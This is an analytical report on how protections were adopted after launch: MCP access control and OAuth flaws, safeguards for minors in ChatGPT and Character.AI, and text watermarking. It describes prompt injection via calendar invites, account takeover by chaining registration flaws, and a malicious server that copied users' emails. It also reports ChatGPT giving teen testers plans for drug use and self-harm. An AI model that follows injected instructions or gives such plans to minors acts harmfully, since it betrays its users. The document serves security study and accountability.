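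A token can be limited to certain actions, such as reading events but not changing them. PKCE protects the code in step 3. The assistant creates a secret before it opens the browser, and the login service accepts the code only from a program that can produce that secret, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

### Registering an unfamiliar assistant

The login service needs the assistant's name, to show to Ana, and its return address, to send the code to the right place. A program's developer usually registers these details in advance, but with MCP, Ana can paste in the address of any server, including one the assistant's maker has never heard of. As the engineer Kenton Varda puts it, agents "don't know what MCPs they'll talk to in advance" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

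The March 2025 version relied on *dynamic client registration*, in which the assistant registers itself automatically when it first connects. Varda adds that "practically nobody" had implemented this method before MCP. Ana does not have to prepare anything, but if the login service accepts registrations from anyone, a criminal can register a program under her assistant's name with a different return address, then send her a link to the genuine login page. If she approves, the code goes to the criminal.

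The Model Context Protocol's maintainers explain on the project's blog that self-registration also burdens the people who run login services. Each installation of an assistant registers separately, so a login service can accumulate thousands of records for one application. The service also has no safe way to notify an assistant that its registration is no longer valid.

In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project began recommending *client ID metadata documents* instead. The assistant's maker publishes a file on its website with the assistant's name and permitted return addresses, and the file's web address identifies the assistant. The login service fetches the file when Ana connects. A criminal cannot put a file on the maker's website, and HTTPS ensures that the login service reads the right site.

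Desktop programs remain a weak point because they receive the code at an address on the user's computer, where another program can pose as the assistant. The Model Context Protocol specification requires login services to display the return address and recommends an extra warning when that address is on the user's computer. The maintainers have also proposed signed statements from the assistant's maker and, eventually, checks by the operating system.

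### Five versions in twenty months

| Version | Main change to access control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None required for remote servers |
| March 2025 | Optional authorisation through OAuth, with self-registration |
| June 2025 | Servers that use OAuth must accept only tokens issued for them |
| November 2025 | Published identity files become the preferred way to register |
| July 2026 | Self-registration officially deprecated |

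Access control is still optional in the latest version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), but operators who adopt OAuth have to follow detailed rules.

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells developers not to use self-registration in new software. Self-registration remains available for login services that do not support the new files, and a new policy on old features keeps it in the protocol until at least July 2027. This creates the kind of overlap Thaler warned about, because an attacker can use the weaker method wherever a login service still accepts it.

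The July version also addresses an attack in which a dishonest login service could trick an assistant that uses many such services at once into handing over a code issued by another. Assistants must now check the issuer's name if a login service's reply includes one, but services are only advised to include it. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) expects a later version to make assistants reject replies without a name, which gives operators time to prepare.

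Other parts of the July release broke compatibility with existing software, mainly to make remote servers easier to run at large scale. The maintainers can therefore impose disruptive changes when they consider them worthwhile. They have been more cautious with self-registration, whose sudden removal would have locked out legitimate users of older login services.

Demand from businesses probably helped drive the work on authorisation. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) describes months of effort to make authorisation suit large companies as well as hobbyists.

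### How many servers are open

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They tried to open an MCP connection to each of 28,715 candidates, and 7,973 replied as a working server would. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

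| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A missing check does not always put someone at risk. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone could query its more than 5,000 records, which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

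The 40.55% figure may not hold for MCP as a whole. The search engines miss many servers behind firewalls and on private networks, and those servers may be better protected. The count also gives a forgotten demonstration server the same weight as one with a million users.

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report from the Internet-scanning company Censys, found 12,520 MCP services that completed a connection without credentials as of 28 April 2026, almost four times the number of open servers in the other study. Censys counted only services that answered, so its figure does not show what share of all servers is open. It counted several services at one address separately, while Zhou and colleagues merged candidates with the same address and port. Censys listed tools but never used them, so some of these services may still require a login before a tool will work.

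Some open servers are probably meant for the public. Censys categorized services by tool name, and several of those categories appear here.

| Type of tool | Open services | Plausibly meant for the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Market data and trading | 411 | Often, since most only provide prices |
| News | 388 | Often |
| Civic and government | 322 | Often, if they only provide local information |
| Direct access to databases | 1,056 | Only if the data are public |
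| Control of a computer | 687 | Rarely |
| Email and other notifications | 145 | Rarely |
| Calendars and meetings | 56 | Rarely |

The first three groups make up at most 9% of the services, but more than half didn't fit any category, so the true public share could be much higher. About 90 services offered a tool with a name like "run_command", which suggests that a stranger could run programs on the machine. A few servers may be traps for intruders. Censys suspects this of one that advertised what looked like a company's production database and secret keys.

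Automated security scanners give unreliable results that make MCP look even worse. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different servers from public code and got more than half of them running. Existing scanners classified 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

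Zhou and colleagues also tested how well OAuth servers enforced their checks. Their method needed self-registration, which 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers supported. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that turned out to require no login. Most of the others failed to connect or had strict company access controls. They tested the remaining 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each.

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
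|---|---|
| Anyone can register a program with any return address | 114 (96%) |
| The login works without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 (68%) |
| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 (61%) |
| The login service accepts a return address that the program never registered | 28 (24%) |
| The login service accepts an invented program identity | 12 (10%) |
| A used code works again | 6 (5%) |

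Attackers can combine these flaws. On one server for documents and projects, an attacker could change the return address and switch off PKCE. If a user then followed the attacker's link and approved the request, the attacker could take over the account. Zhou and colleagues reported their findings to the companies concerned and obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

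The result cannot be generalized to all OAuth servers, because the test covered only 5% of them and left out those with the strictest access controls. Poor OAuth security also occurs outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Still, the tests show that some servers only appear to have reached the enforcing stage, since they reject anonymous callers but an impostor can still gain access.

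### Who should add the missing protections

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers accept responsibility for flaws in the specification and the official software kits, such as authorisation bypasses or leaked tokens. Their *Security Policy* leaves some other duties to the people who build and run applications. It states, for instance, that the kits do not isolate a local server from the rest of the computer, so anyone who wants that isolation must provide it.

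In 2026, a dispute arose over whether the protocol's official software kits or application developers should guard against malicious commands. An assistant starts a local server by running a command stored in its settings, and the kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run any program on the computer. The company OX Security reported this to Anthropic in January and made it public in April. Anthropic replied that local servers work this way on purpose and that the design was "a secure default", according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. In Anthropic's view, the kits need not check the command, and each application's developer must keep attackers from changing the settings.

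This position is reasonable for a program on Ana's own computer. Someone who can edit her settings can usually harm her without MCP, and a software kit cannot determine which programs she wants to run. The position is less convincing for a web application that builds the settings from what strangers type, because every developer must remember the same precaution. Bucknall and colleagues report that the maintainers had moved away from self-registration partly because many server developers lacked the expertise to implement it safely.

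Optional access control for remote servers has a similar justification. A server that only provides news or weather forecasts does not need to identify its callers, and a compulsory login would inconvenience users for little benefit. The official kits could still allow for such servers if they refused anonymous callers by default and let developers declare a server public. An operator who forgot about access control would then not expose a customer database.

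### The comparison with early Internet protocols

Bucknall and colleagues argue that MCP could accumulate a "security deficit" like the Internet's, because the practical and economic obstacles to adding protections grow as more people adopt a protocol. They cite an estimate of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's launch. The Internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of machines.

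Compatibility with old software already limits what MCP's maintainers can do. They had to keep self-registration even after finding a better method. One proposed fix for the problem OX Security reported would have let assistants start only verified servers. No existing local server could then have started in the usual way until its author published a suitable description of it.

Bucknall and colleagues claim to have shown only that the conditions for such a deficit exist in MCP, not that it has one. They acknowledge that the comparison with the Internet is imperfect, because publicly funded researchers developed the Internet's protocols over decades, while companies built MCP in months. Most of MCP's users are still technically skilled, but that may change.

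Some protections depend less than others on wide adoption. A company that requires a login for its calendar server protects the calendar immediately, whatever other operators do, as long as its users' assistants support OAuth. Basic access control is therefore more like HTTPS than signed email, because it doesn't need many adopters to be useful. A new registration method is harder to spread because both assistants and login services must support it.

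MCP's leadership is also much more concentrated than the Internet's was. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, where eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have the most influence. Two lead maintainers have the final say over the protocol itself. Bucknall and colleagues worry that such leaders could block a protection that conflicts with their employers' interests, but concede that concentrated power might also bring protections in faster. Unlike the IETF, the companies that make the leading assistants could refuse to connect to servers without adequate protections.

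Some proposals for MCP follow the example of HTTPS. Someone could offer free, automatic checks of MCP servers, the official development kits could warn users about unverified servers, and large companies or governments could require verification for critical uses. These incentives work only for protections that engineers have already designed, and several important weaknesses of AI agents have no such protection.

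### Prompt injection

The best-known of these weaknesses is *prompt injection*, in which a language model treats text it reads as an instruction. The model receives Ana's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of her calendar all as text, and it cannot reliably separate instructions from information. If a stranger sends her an invitation that contains an instruction, the assistant may follow it. OAuth does not prevent this, because the assistant has a valid token and Ana's permission to use the calendar.

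MCP's designers could have based access control on OAuth from the start, but prompt injection has no complete remedy to defer. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to phishing, which exploits the person reading an email rather than a flaw in the email system. People's susceptibility to scams changes little over time, but AI companies update their models every few months, and each update can remove or introduce weaknesses.

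Some measures limit the damage. A token that only permits reading events keeps a misled assistant from deleting them, though the assistant may still reveal what it has read. An assistant can also request approval before each important action, which helps if the user reads the request carefully. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label their tools as read-only or destructive, so that assistants can use the destructive ones more cautiously. However, each server supplies its own labels, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as harmless. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) discusses the limits of these labels and counts five proposals for new ones.

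Protection against dishonest servers is somewhere between deferred and absent. The team behind MCP's official registry postponed both source code scanning and countermeasures against instructions hidden in tool descriptions. Source code scanners already exist, but the false alarms that Chen and colleagues found suggest that they need more work. A good scanner might have caught an unofficial server for the email service Postmark. The server's author built up trust over 15 versions and then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Checking callers' identities could not have helped, because the callers were legitimate.

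### Case record

These entries describe access control on remote servers.

- *Capability shipped*: 2024.
- *Protection specified*: March 2025, as an optional feature.
- *Protection usable*: 2025, although the safer way to register unfamiliar assistants arrived only that November.
- *Half adopted*: by May 2026, as the share of remote servers found through public search engines that required OAuth or a fixed key (enforcing, though often with flaws). No earlier measurement shows when the share passed half, and OAuth alone has not reached it.
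- *Latest share*: 59.45% of those servers required some credential in the May 2026 study, including 30.45% that used OAuth.
- *What moved it*: the spread of MCP from local to remote use and demand from businesses probably moved the specification. Without measurements over time, the causes of adoption among operators are unknown.

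## Protection of minors in AI chatbots

ChatGPT and Character.AI, two of the best-known AI chatbots, opened to the public in 2022 without parental controls or age estimation. ChatGPT got parental controls after 34 months and age estimation after almost 38. Each company runs its own chatbot, so neither had to wait for others to adopt these protections.

### What the chatbots offered at first

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a general assistant in November 2022. Character.AI is a *companion chatbot* service, where people talk with AI characters that act as friends, partners or fictional figures. It was running by September 2022, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a news article that the site aggregoctt reposted.

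Character.AI asked users for their date of birth, but Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that they could easily enter a false one. PhoneArena said ChatGPT had lacked parental controls since its first day. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service in Italy a month later, after it started asking users there to confirm their age.

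In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds in chats with ChatGPT. It typically warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury (Fortune, 2026).

### Parental controls and crisis alerts

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how the controls work:

1. A parent invites a teenager to link their accounts, or the teenager invites the parent, and the other accepts.
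2. ChatGPT then shows the teenager less graphic content and limits sexual, romantic and violent role play. The parent can turn these limits off, but the teenager cannot.
3. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice mode and image generation.
4. If OpenAI's software detects signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message and phone notification.

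OpenAI expected some false alarms and considered them better than sending no alerts. In 2026 it added alerts for eating disorders and for linked accounts that it had closed over violent threats.

The alerts reach only families that have linked their accounts. A teenager can refuse the invitation or remove the link later, but the parent then gets a notification. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* calls an unlinked account the simplest loophole. Teenagers who hide their ChatGPT use from their parents are probably the least likely to link accounts, and some of them may need the alerts most.

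### How age estimation works

Age estimation can protect teenagers whose parents do nothing. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that combines a user's stated age with other signals, such as how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, or if the estimate is too uncertain, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for minors. An adult restricted by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Character.AI also combines its own model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

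The model can mistake a minor for an adult, which leaves the minor without the protections, or an adult for a minor, which restricts the adult for no reason. OpenAI's model mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder, citing the same report, says about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If both figures are right, the model would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

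TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with the restrictions for teenagers, but gives no error rate. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, a tenth of them minors, and its model flags 88% of the minors but also 5% of the adults. It would restrict 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of the restricted users would be adults. Flagging more accounts would catch more minors but also restrict more adults. Minors are a much larger share of chatbot users than attacks are of network traffic, so false alarms need not outnumber correct ones as heavily as in Trammell's examples.

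### From launch to release

In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI for wrongful death. The 14-year-old had died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to chatbots on the app. On the day of the suit, the company introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

A year later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day and then gradually lower the limit. The ban took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as in stories.

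In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI promised parental controls that month. eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* reported OpenAI's 2 September statement that they would arrive within the month, and OpenAI released them on 29 September. OpenAI announced a second protection, age prediction, on 16 September in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). It began the rollout on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow.

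| | ChatGPT: parental controls | ChatGPT: age estimation | Character.AI: end of open-ended chats for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot launched | November 2022 | November 2022 | By September 2022 |
| First prominent warning | March 2023 (Italy) | March 2023 (Italy) | October 2024 (the lawsuit) |
| First lawsuit over a minor's death | August 2025 | August 2025 | October 2024 |
| Dated plan or announcement | 2 September 2025 | 16 September 2025 | 29 October 2025 |
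| Release | 29 September 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 25 November 2025 |
| Launch to release | 34 months | Almost 38 months | 38 months |
| Lawsuit to release | About 1 month | About 5 months | 13 months |
| Announcement to release | 27 days | 126 days | 27 days |

Technical difficulty can hardly explain most of the 34-month wait for parental controls, because OpenAI released them so soon after promising them. Age estimation is harder, and OpenAI's model still made many errors after a longer wait.

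In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for minors in a version of ChatGPT that turns on automatically for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the model estimates to be under 18. This version adds reminders to take a break and a rule that the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI still lets teenagers have long, open-ended conversations.

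### Legal pressure

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to provide information about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

The following month, California passed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, for example by referring them to a crisis line. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue. But the law does not require companies to verify ages, so a teenager who registers as an adult may miss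 the extra protections.

The financial risk has grown since then. OpenAI faces at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed them to addict children, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026). That settlement concerned social media, but it gives chatbot companies an idea of the cost of such claims.

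Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company had struggled to earn revenue and faced lawsuits over minors' deaths (Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Two days after the filing, a coalition of 40 state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business or its user data must address safety and privacy (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They have only reserved the right to object to a sale (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Their concern is reasonable, because a new owner could weaken any protection that no law or court order requires.

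### Why the companies acted

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI attributed its ban partly to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. It also said that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The day before the announcement, two US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, presented the decision as an example for the industry.

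The ban also affected a fairly small share of users. Fewer than 10% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users said they were under 18, although that count misses minors who claimed to be adults.

OpenAI described its parental controls as part of continuing work and said it had consulted experts, advocacy groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In early September 2025 it said it had been working on safeguards before it announced its plans. This is plausible, because a company can finish a product in a month if it has already built much of it. The Raine suit may therefore have affected the release date more than the decision to build the controls.

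The timing of Character.AI's first changes does not establish what caused them. The company introduced them on the day Setzer's family sued, so it must have started work before the filing. It may have been responding to Setzer's death, expecting a lawsuit, or carrying out an existing plan.

The watchdog's test, the Raine suit, the FTC's inquiry and California's law also came too close together to separate their effects, all falling between August and October 2025. A comparison with companies that faced no such pressure would help, but the FTC's inquiry covered many of the largest chatbot companies.

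OpenAI also had a commercial reason for age estimation. It was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT, as Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reports, and needed a way to keep minors out. Its wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and OpenAI later postponed the adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI kept age estimation, so the feature did not depend on the adult mode, but the plan may well have influenced when the feature arrived.

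Legal and public pressure is a likely reason for the timing of these changes. Both companies had run their chatbots for years before they made their largest changes for minors, and most of those changes came within months of the lawsuits and inquiries of 2025. The dates do not show which source of pressure mattered most, or how much later the companies would have acted without that pressure.

### Tests of ChatGPT's protections

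In November 2025, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute called ChatGPT's account protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", according to Malwarebytes. OpenAI had not yet released age estimation.

The most detailed test since then is Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families, and is partly funded by companies whose products it evaluates. Its researchers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, many of them both before and after the August launch, and rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

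Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. After the launch, it also more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

Other results were worse. Clinical reviewers had marked certain prompts as serious enough to need a crisis resource. Fowler, who works with the institute, reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its responses to these prompts before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

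OpenAI disputes this finding, saying that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). That increase could come from more conversations about distress, whereas the institute sent the same prompts in both rounds. But OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT between rounds, so the institute's comparison does not prove that the teen version caused the decline.

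The crisis alerts also performed poorly. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for an hour, but none of these conversations triggered an alert to a parent account. The only four alerts that arrived were for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

OpenAI replied that linking can take several hours and that many tests may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media says some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert. The delay could explain part of the result, but it is also a weakness, because a parent might set up the link when a child seems to be in crisis.

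Age estimation failed a separate test. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They included hints that they were minors, such as middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide, so a longer test might have ended differently. While it decides, it applies some extra protections, though weaker ones than teenagers normally get.

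There is less evidence about how many families use the controls, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of linked accounts. According to its first figures on teenagers, from October 2026, they use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. If that percentage applies to about 100 million minors, it could still be almost two million people.

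OpenAI also reports that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Many of those chats would have ended soon anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to compare these conversations with similar ones without a reminder.

### Case record

These entries describe ChatGPT's parental controls and age estimation.

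- *Capability shipped*: 2022.
- *Protection specified*: 2025, when OpenAI announced both.
- *Protection usable*: September 2025 for parental controls and January 2026 for age estimation.
- *Half adopted*: unknown for parental controls. Age estimation probably covered more than half of minors during 2026, if the reported error rate holds in ordinary use.
- *Latest share*: no public figure for linked accounts. The reported error rate implies that the model recognises about 88% of minors (switched on), but the institute's tests suggest that it can miss obvious cases for at least a week.
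- *What moved it*: probably lawsuits and attention from regulators in 2025, and for age estimation also OpenAI's plan to allow adult content. The contribution of each is unknown.

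## Creators' opt-out and the marking of AI-made content

ChatGPT also launched without protections for people who may never use it. Artists and writers could not keep their work out of its training, and readers could not reliably tell its text from a person's. In May 2024 OpenAI promised creators an opt-out tool, which it does not appear to have released. Some AI-made content now carries identifying marks. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when EU law began to require such marks.

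### The promise of Media Manager

OpenAI trains its models mainly on publicly available material, including pages that its software copies from the web. On 7 May 2024, in *Our approach to data and AI*, it announced a tool called Media Manager. Creators would tell OpenAI which works they owned and whether it could train on them. Software would then recognise those works in text, images, audio and video from many sources. OpenAI aimed to have the tool in place "by 2025" and hoped to set a standard for the industry.

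Some creators objected immediately. One musician, whom Goldman (2024) cites in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, complained that the offer did not address the material OpenAI had already collected.

OpenAI had not released the tool by the start of 2025, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) called this a missed deadline. People familiar with the project told TechCrunch that OpenAI had rarely viewed it as an important launch. A former employee quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) said, "I don't think it was a priority," and did not remember anyone working on it. Gülen (2025), in *Is OpenAI's promised copyright protection stalled for good?*, reported that a lawyer involved in the project had moved to part-time work. "By 2025" could also have meant during that year, but there is no sign of a release in 2025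 or 2026 either.

Creators had some partial options. Since the summer of 2023, website owners have been able to block OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, by adding instructions to a file called robots.txt. OpenAI (2024) also told the US Copyright Office that it excluded sites that copyright owners had flagged for hosting infringing content.

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her own website and sells it to a newspaper, and a blogger copies it. She can block OpenAI's crawler from her own site, but only the newspaper and the blogger can block it from theirs. She could report the blog as infringing, but not the newspaper, which paid for the picture. OpenAI called the existing controls "incomplete solutions" for this reason, and its Media Manager was supposed to cover all three copies.

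OpenAI said in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (30 October 2026) that it would honour a new robots.txt signal "in the coming months". The signal will let website owners give several AI companies one instruction instead of writing separate rules for each. It draws on work at the IETF, and companies honour it voluntarily. It still works site by site, so it would not help the photographer with the other two copies. The announcement does not mention Media Manager.

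### Why the tool did not arrive

OpenAI had said the tool would require cutting-edge research, but part of the technology already existed. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) mentions that YouTube finds copyrighted material by comparing videos with a database. Recognising a short quotation or a remix is harder, as is confirming that the person who registers a work owns it. These problems could have delayed a complete tool, but they do not explain why a former employee remembered nobody working on one.

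OpenAI also had little incentive to build the tool, because it would have paid for it and lost training material, while creators would have received most of the benefit. The company maintains that training on public material is fair use, which needs no permission under US copyright law. Evan Everist, a partner at the law firm Dorsey, told TechCrunch that copyright owners don't have to forbid copying in advance, and that the tool "may be more about PR".

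EU law already lets copyright owners reserve their rights in a machine-readable form. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI's vison for a social contract* argues that OpenAI was therefore presenting compliance with mandatory law as its own mission. But OpenAI had set its own deadline for Media Manager and faced no specific penalty for missing it.

### How a watermark hides in word choice

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a model chooses. In an example from Anthropic, relayed by iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026), the model could describe the weather as either "grey" or "overcast". A simple watermark could work like this:

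1. The model gives both words the same probability.
2. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, determines which of the two is the favoured word here. In this sentence it is "overcast", but in another it could be "grey".
3. The software draws a word at random twice. If "overcast" comes up at least once, which happens three times in four, the model writes "overcast".

A detector with the same key works out the favoured word at each point and counts how often it appears. A human writer who does not know the key will use it about half the time, compared with 75% for the watermarked model. If the detector flags every passage that uses the favoured word in at least 63 of 100 choices, it will wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human passages.

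| Watermarked passage | Favoured words needed for a flag | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 choices, unedited | 63 | Over 99% |
| 100 choices, half of them rewritten | 63 | About 50% |
| 20 choices, unedited | 16 | About 41% |

Google's SynthID-Text uses a more elaborate version, which chooses each word through a tournament among several candidates. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain that its usual setting does not change how likely the model is to write any given response. The key affects only which of the equally acceptable words the random draw produces.

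Replacing one word also disrupts the pattern in the words that follow, because the favoured word depends on the words before it. If the key uses the four preceding words, a word keeps its mark only when it and those four are all unchanged. Changing a quarter of the words at random would leave just 24% of words meeting that requirement.

The pattern is also weak where the model has few words to choose from. Android Authority repeats Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", which has only one correct continuation. The pattern is weak in computer code for the same reason. When a model proofreads a person's text, only its corrections carry the pattern.

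### A finished watermark that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes a similar system that makes small changes to ChatGPT's word choice and uses a separate detection tool. Nemecek and colleagues summarise OpenAI's reasons for not releasing the watermark: users could remove it, even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag a lot of text, and detection would most affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write.

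False alarms are a serious concern. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, with a detector that finds 95% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 950 essays correctly and 90 wrongly. If students reword the AI essays until the detector finds only 17% of them, it flags 170 correctly and still flags 90 wrongly, so more than a third of the accused students are innocent. This is mainly a reason to restrict the detector or require other evidence. OpenAI could have added the watermark without letting every university use the detector.

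Easy removal is a weaker reason, because many people would not bother to disguise their text. Studies have found that some AI detectors flag non-native speakers' writing unusually often, but those detectors check for predictable prose. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a watermark detector checks for a key instead, so the finding does not carry over directly. A student who writes an essay and asks ChatGPT to improve the English could still end up with a watermarked text.

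Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back from marking AI-made content. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that they often want to offer customers content without any sign that AI made it. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, the business press reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest. A tool meant to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. If only one company adds a watermark, it could lose such customers to competitors.

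Google took that risk without waiting for the EU's marking rule. It has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and when it compared watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly 20 million live responses, it found no difference in user feedback. This suggests that the watermark did not make the text noticeably worse, but it doesn't show whether users would welcome the watermark if they knew about it. Google's use of SynthID-Text also shows that a large company could operate a text watermark while OpenAI was withholding its own.

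### Release under EU law

OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described the plan as a response to the EU AI Act. OpenAI planned to add the watermark to text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming assistant, for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. A month later, TIMEWELL (2026) still described the EU launch as "rolling out".

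OpenAI had the same technology everywhere but made it the default only where a law required marking, which is good evidence that the law caused the release. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the company has not said whether it will extend the default to other countries.

Anthropic also acted under the EU law but applied its watermark worldwide. Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 carries a watermark that is similar to SynthID-Text and that users cannot turn off. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 watermarked models, including older ones. On six of these, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

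Detection rates vary considerably between tests. OpenAI published figures for passages about psychology, which Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on answers from two small models that anyone can download. Both tests aimed for a false alarm rate of 1%. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens are roughly 150 words.

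| Test | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, textGrain | About 80% | About 95% |
| Nemecek and colleagues, SynthID-Text | 39% | 56–59% |

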